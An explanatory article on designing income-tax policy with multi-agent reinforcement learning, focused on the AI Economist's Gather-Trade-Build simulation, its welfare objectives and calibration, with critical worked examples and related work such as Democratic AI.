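# Designing tax and other government policy with multi-agent reinforcement learning in simulated economies

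## What it means to design a policy by simulation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several computer programs at once, each of which learns by trial and error. Since about 2020, researchers have used it to design government policy, mainly income tax. They build a small artificial economy in which programs called agents stand in for workers, firms or whole regions, and another program, the planner, stands in for the government. The agents learn how to do well for themselves under the current rules, while the planner learns which rules score highest on a measure of social welfare that the researchers have chosen. The best-known such system is the AI Economist, which a team at the software company Salesforce and Harvard University developed between 2020 and 2022.

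### Taxes and the response to them

Choosing a tax rate is difficult because the rate affects how much people earn. Take an economy of two people, a builder who earns 100 coins a year and a gatherer who earns 20. The planner takes 40% of all income and pays the revenue back in equal shares (lump-sum redistribution). If both keep earning the same, the tax raises 48 coins and the gatherer ends the year with 36 instead of 20. But if the builder works less as the tax rises and earns only 60 coins at this rate, the tax raises 32 coins, the gatherer ends with 28 and the builder with 52, and total income falls from 120 to 80. If the rate is 80% and the builder earns just 20 coins, both people end with 20. The economy is then perfectly equal, but total income has fallen by two-thirds and the gatherer is no better off than with no tax.

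Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, picture the choice of tax system as a line between two extremes. One is a free market with no tax and the highest output, and the other is full redistribution, which makes incomes equal but risks a large drop in output. A tax system is good if no change of rates could raise equality without lowering output, or raise output without lowering equality. Many systems can meet this standard, so choosing among them takes a judgment about how much equality is worth.

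Real income taxes usually divide income into brackets, each with its own marginal tax rate, which is the share the state takes from the next unit of income. With a rate of 10% up to 50 coins and 40% above that, someone who earns 60 coins pays 9 in tax, or 15% of the total, but keeps only 60% of the next coin. Whether an extra hour of work is worth it depends on the marginal rate rather than the average. *Costing personal income tax changes* (2024), from Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, gives an example in which cutting the rate in the country's second bracket by one percentage point would save everyone with a taxable income above $111,733 about $559. The cut would give none of them a new reason to earn more, because their marginal rate would stay the same.

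Economists measure the strength of the response with the elasticity of income, the percentage by which income rises when the share of it that people keep rises by one percent. The builder in the example has an elasticity of one and the gatherer an elasticity of zero. The elasticity can determine whether a tax rise increases revenue. The Parliamentary Budget Officer considers a one-point rise in the federal rate on incomes above $500,000, which would affect roughly 106,000 people with an average taxable income of $1.187 million. If nobody reacted, the government would collect about $728 million more. With an elasticity of 0.2, the office's formula reduces that gain by about $173 million, and with an elasticity above about 0.84, the government would lose money.

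Designers of a simulation have no single elasticity of taxable income to use. The Canadian office uses 0.1 for most of the income distribution, while its British counterpart used 0.5 for incomes above £150,000 in 2024. Neisser (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, pooled 1,720 estimates from 61 studies and concluded that elasticities "are not immutable parameters". In a summary on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy, Neisser put the average at 0.287 for income before deductions and 0.403 for income after them.

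### What the state cannot see

A government that knew everyone's earning power could tax the builder for being able to earn more, and the builder could not reduce that tax by working less. But governments can observe only how much people earn, not how much they could earn, as Blundell and Preston (2019) explain in *Principles of tax design, public policy and beyond*. The economist James Mirrlees made this information problem central to the subject. A builder who cuts back to earning 20 coins looks the same to the tax office as the gatherer. A workable tax schedule therefore has to leave the builder better off earning a builder's income than cutting back to the gatherer's, a condition that economists call incentive compatibility.

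The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1996), announcing the Nobel prize that Mirrlees shared with William Vickrey, began its account of optimal income taxation with Francis Edgeworth, who argued in 1897 that the state should even out all differences in income. In the 1940s Vickrey objected that people take the tax schedule into account when they decide how hard to work, and that the state does not know their productivity. He formulated the problem but could not solve it. Mirrlees solved it in 1971, and described public policy problems in general as "optimization subject to maximization constraints", meaning that the government does the best it can, given that everyone else is also doing the best they can. His first calculations gave surprisingly low and nearly flat rates, while later work with different assumptions gave higher ones, often highest in the middle of the income range. In 2001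 Emmanuel Saez recast the theory as a formula that needs only the income distribution and the elasticity, and the tax schedule from that formula became the main benchmark for the AI Economist.

An elasticity is estimated from data on how people behaved under past taxes, so it is open to an objection known as the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that the statistical relations in an economic model reflect people's decisions, which depend on the policy in force, so the relations change when the policy does. A model can therefore forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for comparing policies. In one of Lucas's examples, the government announces a temporary tax surcharge, and people spend a larger part of their remaining income while it lasts because they expect it to end. A model fitted to normal years will miss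 this.

### Learning by trial and error, on two levels

Another way to find out how people might respond is to simulate people who learn through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program observes some part of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called a reward. In the AI Economist, each simulated person, or agent, observes the map around it, its own coins and materials, its own skill, market prices and the current tax rates. It then chooses an action, such as moving, offering wood for sale or building a house. Its reward is the change in its utility, a score that goes up with the coins it owns and down with the labour it has performed. The function that maps observations to actions is the agent's strategy, and here it is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. At first the agent acts more or less at random. Training then makes actions more likely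 if they led to high reward over the rest of the run, so an agent can learn to do the work of gathering stone in order to sell it later.

Machine-learning papers call a strategy a "policy", which can be confusing when the subject is government. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, warn readers that the word has more than one meaning.

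This takes an enormous number of attempts, so the economy has to be simulated. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts two research cultures. Economists mostly work with records of what people did, and their main difficulty is telling cause from coincidence. Reinforcement learning researchers usually control the world they study and can rerun it under any conditions, limited only by computing time. Simulation removes the shortage of data, but the data are only as good as the simulated world.

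Learning is harder when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. A gatherer may learn that wood sells for a good price, but only because a builder is buying it. If the builder changes strategy, what the gatherer learned no longer holds. An agent can also easily mistake another agent's experiments for random noise.

Learning is harder when the planner also learns, because a simulated worker's reward depends on income after tax, and the planner keeps changing the tax. DeepMind's AlphaGo did not face this problem, since the definition of winning at Go stayed fixed throughout its training. The planner can only judge a tax schedule fairly once the agents have adjusted to it. If it raises a rate while they are still behaving as they did under the old one, the resulting welfare score is misleading. This arrangement is called two-level learning.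 On the inner level, the agents look for the strategies that serve them best under given rules. On the outer level, the planner looks for the rules that give the best result once the agents have found those strategies.

This is Mirrlees's problem, approached with learning instead of algebra. Game theorists call the solution a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader has chosen its best rule given that the followers respond optimally to it. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that theory offers few guarantees that training will reach this equilibrium exactly, so the evidence that it gets close has to come from experiments.

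### How the method differs from its forerunners

A great advantage of optimal tax theory is that anyone can trace a formula back to its assumptions, but this requires a very simple economy. In the standard model each person decides only how much to work, and nobody's choice affects anybody else's. Economists have extended the theory to several periods under the name of new dynamic public finance, but according to *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), concrete results exist only for economies with two steps. Those models also leave out trade between people. In a simulation, a tax on a builder can reduce what a gatherer earns from selling wood, and no one has to derive the effect in advance. The planner in *The AI Economist* still cannot observe skill, which is Mirrlees's central restriction, but it can observe trades, incomes and possessions.

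Econometric estimates, by contrast, have the advantage of coming from real taxpayers. But the Parliamentary Budget Officer cautions that an elasticity is useful for small reforms and may overstate or understate the response to large ones. The Officer adds that elasticities generally leave out long-term effects, such as a change of career, for which there is no agreed magnitude. A government that wants to compare its present tax with a very different one has little data to go on, even apart from the Lucas critique.

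Agent-based models most resemble the AI Economist, because they also simulate individuals and observe what happens. A Santa Fe Institute history of the field, *Agent-Based Modeling*, traces it to simple grid games around 1970. In the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 game, a slight preference for living near similar people was enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods. Economists kept the approach at the margins for decades. The individuals in these models typically follow rules written by the modeller, so they respond to a new tax only in ways the modeller anticipated. Learning agents can find responses that nobody wrote down, such as moving income from one tax year to another to pay less. But modellers can copy fixed rules from observed human behaviour, including mistakes, and run them on a large scale. Zheng and colleagues cite a housing-market model with millions of individuals, while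 their own economies had four or ten. The agents in their economies also pursue self-interest far more single-mindedly than people do.

Computer scientists had meanwhile been automating mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to the rules that would bring it about. In Vickrey's second-price auction, a classic example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody can gain by misstating what the object is worth to them. By 2019 researchers were training neural networks to design auctions, and most of this work also made honest bidding the best choice, which spares the designer from having to model how bidders learn. Income tax offers no such shortcut in an economy where people gather, trade and build for years. The closest work that Zheng and colleagues found in 2020 used reinforcement learning to match buyers with sellers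 and to place advertisements for the Chinese internet companies Taobao and Baidu. These projects allowed users' behaviour to respond to new rules, but none of them dealt with tax.

### The AI Economist, 2020 to 2022

The project appeared as a preprint on 28 April 2020. Stephan Zheng and Richard Socher of Salesforce Research conceived and directed it. Zheng and Alexander Trott built the simulator and the learning system, and David Parkes of Harvard helped develop the theory. The team reported that in a simulation with four agents, the planner's taxes improved a combined measure of equality and productivity by 16% over the Saez schedule. They also tested one learned tax schedule with paid participants who played a version of the game online.

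Two more preprints followed in August 2021. In one, Trott and colleagues extended the method beyond tax to the Covid-19 pandemic. Their planner is the US federal government, which sets direct payments to citizens, and their agents are the fifty states and Washington, D.C., which choose how strict their health measures are. The other, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), returned to income tax with larger economies and checked its results against theory. A revised version appeared in the journal *Science Advances* on 4 May 2022 and is the one most later work cites.

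In 2022, Zheng and colleagues reported that the planner improved on the Saez schedule by 12% on equality and productivity combined in the four-agent world, down from 16% in 2020. It improved by 8% on a measure that averages everyone's utility with extra weight on the poor. With ten agents in the same layout, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The 2020 experiments assigned starting places at random and the 2022 experiments assigned them by skill, so the drop from 16% to 12% need not mean that the method got worse, but it does suggest that the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the details of the world. In a one-step economy that meets the theory's assumptions, the planner arrived at almost the same schedule as Saez's formula.

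The team also wrote that the framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the agents adapt to every new tax schedule. That is true inside the simulation, but real people might not adapt in the same way. The team presented the absence of simplifying assumptions as an advantage over theory, which seems too generous, since a grid world in which everyone shares one formula for weighing money against effort is a large assumption. Rawat calls the welfare result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking depends on the chosen measure of welfare and the agents cannot respond in ways the simulation does not include.

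Salesforce made stronger claims in its publicity than in its scientific papers. In a blog post on the 2022 paper, it asked whether humans or AI could design the more effective tax policy and answered that "AI does it better", although it also called the work an initial step and stressed that people set the goal. In the 2020 paper, the researchers wrote that they did not endorse the learned tax schedule for use in the real economy. In the 2022 paper, they called their results a first step, "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy", and noted that the simulation had few agents and was not grounded in real-world data. They had asked two outside experts to review the ethical risks, and they warned that, as simulations improved, there would be a growing risk that someone could rig one to increase inequality and conceal that choice by presenting the policy as the output of an AI system.

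## Building the simulated economy

Zheng and colleagues tested their planner in Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated economy where agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade these materials with one another and use them to build houses, which earn coins. As in Mirrlees's tax problem, agents differ in skill, earn money by working and would rather not work. Gather-Trade-Build adds trade and the passage of time. The agents' reaction to any tax follows from the rules of the simulation.

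### The rules

The grid is 25 by 25 cells with four agents and 40 by 40 with ten. Some cells are sources of wood or stone, and their locations are the same in every episode (one play-through of the game). A source holds at most one unit. An agent collects the unit by stepping onto the source, which then refills with a probability of 1% at each time step. Agents cannot move through water, other agents or other agents' houses. Every agent starts with no coins. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, split into ten tax years of 100 steps each.

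At each step every agent picks one of 50 actions. Almost all of them cost labour, a number that adds up over the episode.

| Action | Options | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move one cell up, down, left or right | 4 | 0.21, plus 0.21 if the agent collects something |
| Offer to buy or sell one unit of wood or stone at a price from 0 to 10 coins | 44 | 0.05 |
| Build a house | 1 | 2.1 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 |

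An agent can build a house on the cell where it stands, using one wood and one stone, unless that cell is a source or already has a house. The agent immediately receives between 10 and 30 coins. The amount equals its build-skill, which differs between agents and stays fixed during an episode. Agents also have a gather-skill, the chance of picking up a bonus unit, but Zheng and colleagues found that it did not affect the best way to behave.

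Agents trade through a continuous double auction, as on a stock exchange, so buyers and sellers don't have to meet on the grid. An agent posts a bid (an offer to buy) or an ask (an offer to sell) for one unit, and the order stays open for 50 steps unless it is matched sooner. An agent can have at most five open orders for the same material and can't offer coins or materials it doesn't have. Two orders match when the bid is at least as high as the ask. If a new order could match several others, it is matched with the one at the best price, then the oldest, with any remaining ties broken at random. The trade uses the price of the older order. For example, if asks for stone are open at 3 and 7 coins and a bid arrives at 8, the bid is matched with the ask at 3, and the buyer pays 3. If the bid at 8 had been open when the ask at 3 arrived, the buyer would have paid 8.

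Each agent sees an 11 by 11 window around itself, which is about a fifth of the smaller grid. Besides the prices, tax rates and personal details already mentioned, it sees the number of open orders at each price and a list of everyone's income in the previous year, without names. The planner gets that list with names. In 2020 it also saw the whole map, but the team later stopped giving it the map because pilot experiments had shown that this made no difference. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), by other researchers, uses a modified two-agent version of the game and restricts the planner further by hiding inventories as well as skills.

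The code for the game is available in Salesforce's *ai-economist* repository on GitHub, which Salesforce last updated in August 2023 and has archived. The code is modular, and each "component" adds one dynamic to the world, according to the package's PyPI page. *EconoJax* (Ponse, Plaat and colleagues, 2024) is a faster alternative without the grid. Gathering is a single action whose yield depends on skill and chance, so agents never move. Training 100 agents took about 13 minutes, whereas experiments with the original had taken days.

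### What a coin is worth

An agent tries to maximise its utility, u, which depends on the coins it holds, C, and the labour it has performed since the start of the episode, L:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η) − L, with η = 0.23

The labour part is linear, so every unit of effort is equally unpleasant. In the coin part, an extra coin is worth less to an agent that already holds more coins, and the parameter η (eta) sets how quickly this value falls. At η = 0 it would not fall at all. At η = 0.23, one more coin is worth about 0.35 to an agent that holds 100 coins and about 0.20 to an agent that holds 1,000.

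An agent with a build-skill of 20 earns 20 coins per house. To build one from scratch, it might walk six steps and pick up one wood and one stone on the way. Each step and each pickup adds 0.21 to its labour, and building adds 2.1, for a total of about 3.8. If the agent already holds 100 coins, the 20 coins from the house add about 6.8 to its utility, so building is clearly worthwhile. If it holds 1,000 coins, the gain is only about 4.1, and building is barely worthwhile. At around 1,400 coins, the gain no longer exceeds the labour, so the agent should stop building.

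With a build-skill of 10, a house adds about 3.4 to the utility of an agent with 100 coins and about 2.0 to that of an agent with 1,000. Both gains are smaller than the utility lost to labour. An agent with this skill should build houses from scratch only until it holds about 64 coins, then earn another way or rest.

The same arithmetic explains why a tax discourages work here. A marginal tax rate of 50% cuts the builder's income from a 20-coin house to 10 coins, ignoring the builder's share of the redistributed revenue. An agent with 100 coins that would have built without the tax now has no reason to. The simulation produces this response without a specified elasticity. Redistribution also discourages work, though less strongly, because an agent that receives coins values the next coin a little less. Because the formula counts coins accumulated over the whole episode, a successful agent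 has less reason to work in the ninth year than in the first.

These decisions are close enough that small changes in η can reverse them. Ponse and colleagues used 0.27 and say this mirrors the AI Economist, but the parameter tables of both the 2020 and the 2021 paper give 0.23. With 0.27, the 20-coin house adds about 5.6 for the agent with 100 coins and 3.1 for the agent with 1,000, so the richer agent would no longer build it from scratch. η is therefore worth checking before comparing results between the two simulators.

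### Skills, maps and American incomes

Zheng and colleagues drew build-skills from a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long upper tail that economists often use for high incomes. They clipped it so that no agent earns more than three times the minimum for a house. In the four-agent game of 2020, the payouts were 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. They describe these as the quartile means of a clipped Pareto distribution with exponent 4 and scale 1. Following that description literally gives lower values (about 10.4 coins for the bottom quartile), so copying the four payouts is safer than recomputing them.

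The simulation uses two maps, which determine the resources each agent can reach. In Open-Quadrant, used with both four and ten agents, water divides the grid into four areas with passages between them. One area has wood, one has stone, one has both and one has neither. In the later experiments, agents' starting areas depend on their skill. The least skilled quarter start in the wood area, the next quarter in the stone area, the third quarter in the area with both, and the most skilled quarter in the empty area. The most skilled builders therefore have to travel to gather materials or buy them from other agents.

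Split-World always has ten agents, and water that they cannot cross divides the grid in two. The top half has wood and stone and the bottom half has only stone, so agents at the bottom must buy wood from agents at the top to build houses. The four versions of Split-World differ in who lives at the top. One version puts the three most skilled agents there, another the three least skilled, and another two from the middle. These versions were used to test whether the planner would adjust its taxes when the same agents had different access to resources.

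The layout of the map can strongly affect a simulated economy. In *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Emergence of Social Classes*, Dizaji added iron and three kinds of house to the game, then compared a map with resources in separate vertical bands to one with resources spread evenly. The even map gave higher total income and lower equality, although the banded map had slightly more resources. In three of four simulations on the banded map, incomes fell to zero before the end. But Dizaji ran each setting only once, and the planner in those experiments returned tax revenue to the richer agents, so the result can't be assumed to hold in the original game. It does suggest that a finding from a single map needs checking on others.

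The team let one coin stand for $1,000 and used the 2018 US federal income tax brackets. They then adjusted the build-skills and labour costs until trained agents had to choose carefully how to earn income and their income distribution was roughly the same shape as that of the United States in 2018. In 2020 they based this comparison on preliminary experiments under the US tax rates.

This calibration is loose, and it leaves out how strongly incomes respond to tax rates, which matters most for tax. Two economies can have the same spread of incomes under one tax and respond very differently to another. In the four-agent Open-Quadrant game, Zheng and colleagues report that a standard regression of incomes on tax rates gives an elasticity of about 0.87. Neisser's average for real taxpayers was 0.287 for income before deductions. The simulated workers' incomes are therefore spread much like Americans'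 but fall about three times as sharply when the tax rises. The match in spread is also coarse, because a four-agent episode produces only 40 annual incomes. Newer simulators are far larger, and *JaxMARL-BC* (2026), built for a different kind of economic model, scales to hundreds of thousands of independent learners.

### Gatherers and builders

The agents start training with no built-in knowledge of wood, houses or prices, and by the end they have divided the work between them. In an example episode from 2020, without taxes, the agent with a payout of 11.3 coins per house only gathered and sold wood, and the agent with a payout of 13.3 did the same with stone. The agent with a payout of 16.5 built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling. The most skilled agent bought materials and spent nearly all its time building. Zheng and colleagues report that this pattern was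 typical. They found the same split in their later work, where the most skilled agent also worked hardest, earned the most and ended with the highest utility.

They call this specialisation emergent because no rule assigns any agent a trade. It also matches economic theory, in which people specialise in the work that earns them the most income for their labour.

The payouts explain this. If wood and stone each sell for 4 coins, an agent that has just collected one of each can sell both, earning 8 coins for 0.1 labour, or build, earning its payout for 2.1 labour. Building therefore earns some extra coins for 2.0 extra labour, and whether those coins are worth it depends on how many the agent already has.

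| Coins per house | Extra coins from building instead of selling | Coins held at which selling becomes better | What the agent did in the 2020 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 3.3 | 0 | Gathered and sold wood |
| 13.3 | 5.3 | about 60 | Gathered and sold stone |
| 16.5 | 8.5 | about 530 | Built at first, then gathered and sold |
| 22.2 | 14.2 | about 5,000 | Built almost all the time |

The calculation ignores distances, the limited number of steps and the effect of sales on the price. Even so, it predicts all four roles, including the switch in the middle of the episode.

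The price of 4 coins comes from *aie train*, a personal project on GitHub that retrains agents with the settings of Salesforce's tutorial, so its results are only an illustration. The best builder bought 104 wood and 96 stone at about 4 coins each and earned about 22 coins for each of the 108 houses it built. Two agents built nothing and sold wood or stone instead. By these figures, the builder finished with roughly 1,600 coins and the two gatherers with roughly 210 and 280. Payouts that differed by a factor of two led to incomes that differed by a factor of about six or more, which leaves a planner much to redistribute.

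### How much the designers put in

If four payouts and a price are enough to predict each agent's role, it is unclear how much of the specialisation emerged in training. The designers chose the agents' skills, which nearly determine their roles. In the later experiments, starting places also encourage these roles, since the least skilled agents begin next to the wood and the most skilled begin with no resources nearby. But the 2020 agents specialised from random starting places, so starting places cannot fully explain the specialisation.

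The learning is still an achievement, because the agents had to discover that they could sell materials, that building houses earns money, and that buying materials can be better than gathering them. Specialisation confirms that training finds profitable behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the economy resembles a real one, because almost any economy with unequal building payouts and a market for materials would produce some division of labour.

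Agents with fixed skills also can't respond to a tax in some of the ways real workers can. A worker facing a high marginal rate may decide against retraining or a promotion, the kind of long-term effect that the Parliamentary Budget Officer noted is missing from most elasticities. An agent with a payout of 11.3 keeps it whatever the planner does. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) instead placed six identical language-model agents in each of 24 simulated worlds to see whether economic differences would arise from announced roles or from rights over scarce resources.

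A less obvious objection is that Zheng and colleagues trained a single neural network and used it for every agent. The agents behave differently only because each feeds its own skill, surroundings, inventory and memory into that network. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sharing a network makes trade much easier to discover. An offer to buy achieves nothing until somebody offers to sell, so two separate learners have to discover trading at about the same time. With a shared network, once two copies complete a trade, every other copy can start looking for trades deliberately. Sharing also prevents any agent from learning a strategy sooner or better than its competitors.

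Johanson and colleagues consider the shared network a reasonable way to save computing time. But they wanted to see trade arise with as little help as possible, so they trained each agent separately in their own simulated world, Fruit Market. Learning to trade there was hard, and an agent design only a few years older than their main one mostly got the worst possible score.

Ponse and colleagues tested part of the objection in EconoJax. They trained some populations with a separate network for each agent and others with one network for all, and varied the number of resources to give agents more or less room to specialise. Both methods produced roughly the same spread of behaviour, so sharing a network probably does not create the division of labour or suppress much variety, at least in a world without a map. The experiment does not settle what happens when people differ in how well they respond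 to taxes. A wealthy taxpayer with a good accountant can respond better than a wage earner who has never read the tax code, and a planner trained on equally capable agents has never had to deal with that difference.

The game's design also simplifies trade. Its market spans the whole grid, so a unit of wood sold in one corner is instantly available in the opposite one. Johanson and colleagues note that this rules out regional prices, marketplaces and the work of carrying goods to a buyer. In Fruit Market, agents could only trade with others nearby. Fruit became cheaper where it was plentiful, and some agents learned to buy it there and carry it to places where it cost more. Because Gather-Trade-Build has no such merchants, it can't show how a tax might discourage them.

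The most serious simplification is that no agent buys a house. An agent that builds one receives newly created coins. Zheng and colleagues interpret these coins as coming from a part of the economy they did not model, and build-skill as the value that this outside market places on an agent's houses. That value does not fall as more houses are built. The builder in *aie train* received as much for its last house as for its first, while in a real town the 108th new house would probably sell for less. Since coins enter the economy only through building, total income is the number of houses each agent builds multiplied by its payout, summed across agents, and trade only moves coins between them. A tax can change how many houses are built and what wood costs, but it cannot change what a house is worth or whether anyone can afford one. To study those effects, researchers need economies in which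 firms sell to consumers who also earn wages.

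## Choosing the government's objective and its levers

Before training begins, researchers must give the planner a number to maximise and a set of rules it may change. The number comes from a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's outcomes into one measure of how well the society is doing. Zheng and colleagues used two such functions and let the planner change only the marginal rates of an income tax.

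### Equality times productivity

The first function starts from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality based on the gaps between people. If there are N agents and agent i holds C_i coins, then

Gini = (sum of |C_i − C_j| over all i and j) / (2 × N × total coins)

The index is 0 when everyone holds the same amount. Its maximum is (N−1)/N, when one agent holds everything, which is only 0.75 with four agents. Zheng and colleagues therefore rescale it, so that 1 means perfect equality and 0 means that one agent has it all:

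Equality = 1 − N/(N−1) × Gini

Productivity is the total number of coins, and the planner's score is equality × productivity.

Suppose four agents hold 100, 200, 300 and 1,400 coins. The six gaps between them add up to 4,000, and the formula counts each gap twice, so the Gini index is 8,000 / (2 × 4 × 2,000) = 0.5. Equality is 0.33 and the score is 667. If the planner takes half of everyone's income and pays the revenue back in equal shares of 250 coins, the agents end with 300, 350, 400 and 950. This halves every gap, raises equality to 0.67 and doubles the score to 1,333. The tax would therefore score at least as well as no tax even if it cut output by up to half, provided everyone's income shrank in proportion.

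That is a strong preference for equality, as multiplying out the formulas shows. The score is a weighted sum of the agents' coins, with weights that depend only on each agent's rank from poorest to richest. With four agents, a coin counts 2 if the poorest agent holds it, 4/3 for the next, 2/3 for the third and 0 for the richest. In general, the k-th poorest of N agents has a weight of 2(N−k)/(N−1). The planner gains nothing from the richest agent's coins except as a source of tax revenue. If the agent with 1,400 coins had stopped at 300 and the others had earned no more, output would have dropped from 2,000 to 900 and the score would still be 667.

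The size of the gap between two agents' coin holdings doesn't matter either. Moving a coin from the agent with 1,400 to the agent with 300 adds 2/3 to the score, and so does moving a coin from the agent with 300 to the agent with 200. Many people would care more about the second transfer.

With two agents, the weights are 2 and 0, so the score is twice what the poorer one has. In the introduction's builder and gatherer economy, the score is 40 with no tax, 56 with the 40% tax and 40 with the 80% tax. The formula does not include labour, so the score rises even if everyone works twice as hard to earn one more coin.

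### Weighting people by income

The second function does count labour, because it adds up the agents' utilities instead of their coins:

Welfare = ω_1 u_1 + … + ω_N u_N, with each weight ω_i proportional to 1/C_i and all weights adding up to 1

In the example, the weights are 0.525, 0.2625, 0.175 and 0.0375, so the poorest agent's utility counts 14 times as much as the richest's. An extra coin also adds less utility for an agent who has more coins, so with the weights held fixed, a coin for the poorest agent is worth about 26 times as much as a coin for the richest.

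Zheng and colleagues describe the weights in two ways, which matters for anyone reproducing their work. Their general description uses income before tax, while their formula uses the coins an agent holds, which already reflect tax and redistribution. After the 50% tax in the example, the poorest agent's weight is 0.34 under the formula but stays at 0.525 under the description.

They also call this objective "utilitarian", although utilitarians ordinarily weight everyone equally. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making*, use the word for the plain sum of utilities. They list two alternatives: Nash welfare, the N-th root of the product of the utilities, and an egalitarian objective, the utility of the worst-off agent. The latter is often called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities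 should be judged by how they affect the worst-off.

The table applies each objective to the four agents, with and without the 50% tax. It uses the utility formula from Gather-Trade-Build but leaves out labour, and assumes that any fall in output reduces all incomes by the same percentage.

| Objective | Score with no tax | Score with the tax | Fall in output that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
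| Plain sum of utilities | 565 | 604 | 8% |
| Nash welfare | 104 | 141 | 32% |
| Equality times productivity | 667 | 1,333 | 50% |
| Inverse-income-weighted utility | 74 | 130 | 52% |
| Utility of the worst-off agent | 44 | 104 | 67% |

So a tax that reduced output by a fifth would be a mistake under the first objective and a clear success under the other four. If agents worked less as output fell, an even larger fall would count as an improvement under the objectives based on utility, since labour lowers utility. The two objectives that Zheng and colleagues chose give similar results here and put heavy weight on equality, which favours a redistributing planner in comparisons with a free market. The choice of objective can also change how the baselines rank. In their experiments, the Saez tax always beat the US schedule on inverse-income-weighted utility, but the US schedule often won on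 equality times productivity. With ten agents, the planner's schedules also differed between the two objectives.

Zheng and colleagues discount each step by a factor of 0.998 during training, so an improvement 500 steps away counts for about 0.37 as much as an immediate one. From the start of an episode, the factor falls to about 0.17 by the start of the tenth tax year. They chose the discount because it makes learning easier, but it also makes the planner's training objective favour early gains.

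### Seven rates and an equal share

The planner's levers are much cruder than its objective. Zheng and colleagues fixed seven income brackets, with boundaries at 9, 39, 84, 160, 204 and 510 coins. At the start of each tax year, the planner either leaves each bracket's marginal rate unchanged or sets it between 0 and 100%, in steps of five percentage points. With 21 rates per bracket, there are about 1.8 billion possible schedules.

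The US schedule, one of the baselines, uses the same brackets. An agent that earns 100 coins in a year pays:

| Part of income | Rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| First 9 coins | 10% | 0.90 |
| Next 30 coins | 12% | 3.60 |
| Next 45 coins | 22% | 9.90 |
| Last 16 coins | 24% | 3.84 |
| Total: 100 coins | | 18.24 |

The agent pays about 18% of its income in tax but would pay 24% of its next coin. The planner cannot copy this schedule exactly, because it can only set rates in multiples of 5% and the schedule includes rates of 12%, 22% and 24%.

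Income means the change in an agent's coins since the start of the year, so a builder that spends coins on wood lowers its taxable income. At the end of the year, the planner collects the tax and returns all the revenue to the agents in equal shares. It cannot spend the revenue on roads or schools, pay more to the poor than to the rich, move the brackets or tax wealth. It also cannot set a negative rate, which some governments in effect do when they top up low wages. Poor agents can gain from the tax system only through the equal share, which they receive whether or not they work.

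All agents face the same tax schedule, so the planner cannot set personal rates even though it sees each agent's income. But with only four agents, the most skilled builder is the only one who earns enough to fall in the bracket from 204 to 510 coins, so the rate for that bracket is effectively a personal rate. A government with millions of taxpayers could not use tax brackets to target individuals this precisely.

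### Part of the tax comes back

Small numbers also weaken the tax itself. After tax and redistribution, an agent with income z_i has

z_i − T(z_i) + (T(z_1) + … + T(z_N)) / N

where T(z) is the tax on income z. Suppose the agent earns one more coin at a marginal rate τ, and nobody else's income changes. Its tax rises by τ, but total revenue also rises by τ, and the agent gets back 1/N of that. It therefore keeps 1 − τ + τ/N of the coin, which means that its effective marginal rate is τ × (N−1)/N.

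With four agents, the effective tax rate is three quarters of the stated rate, so a 50% tax works like a 37.5% tax. Even at 100%, an agent keeps a quarter of each extra coin. A 50% tax works like a 45% tax with ten agents and a 49.5% tax with a hundred. In a real country, the difference is negligible.

The rebate is enough to change what agents do. In the earlier example, which ignored the rebate, a 50% tax stopped a builder with 100 coins from building a 20-coin house. With the rebate, the builder keeps 12.5 coins in a four-agent economy. These add about 4.3 to its utility, more than the 3.8 it loses to labour, so it should build. In a ten-agent economy it keeps 11 coins, and the utility gained almost exactly equals the utility lost to labour.

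Rates from a four-agent simulation therefore should not be compared directly with rates from a ten-agent one, let alone with a real tax code. The rebate also affects the elasticity of 0.87 that Zheng and colleagues estimated, because they measured it against the share of income left by the stated rate. At a rate of around 50%, a 1% rise in that share raises the share each of four agents keeps after the rebate by only about 0.6%. Measured against the share kept after the rebate, the elasticity would be nearer 1.45, even further from the estimates for real taxpayers.

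### Training a planner to win votes

In the AI Economist, the researchers choose the planner's objective. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried to avoid choosing it themselves by training a planner to win the votes of the people living under its rules. They used a simple investment game instead of a whole economy.

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. The "head" player always gets 10, and the three "tail" players get equal amounts, between 2 and 10 each. Everyone privately decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to that player, so a player earns the most by contributing nothing. In the experiments, contributions under equal shares fell from round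 to round.

Koster and colleagues compared the planner's rule with three others. The strict egalitarian rule pays equal shares. The libertarian rule pays players 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so a player who gives 2 out of 2 gets as much as one who gives 10 out of 10.

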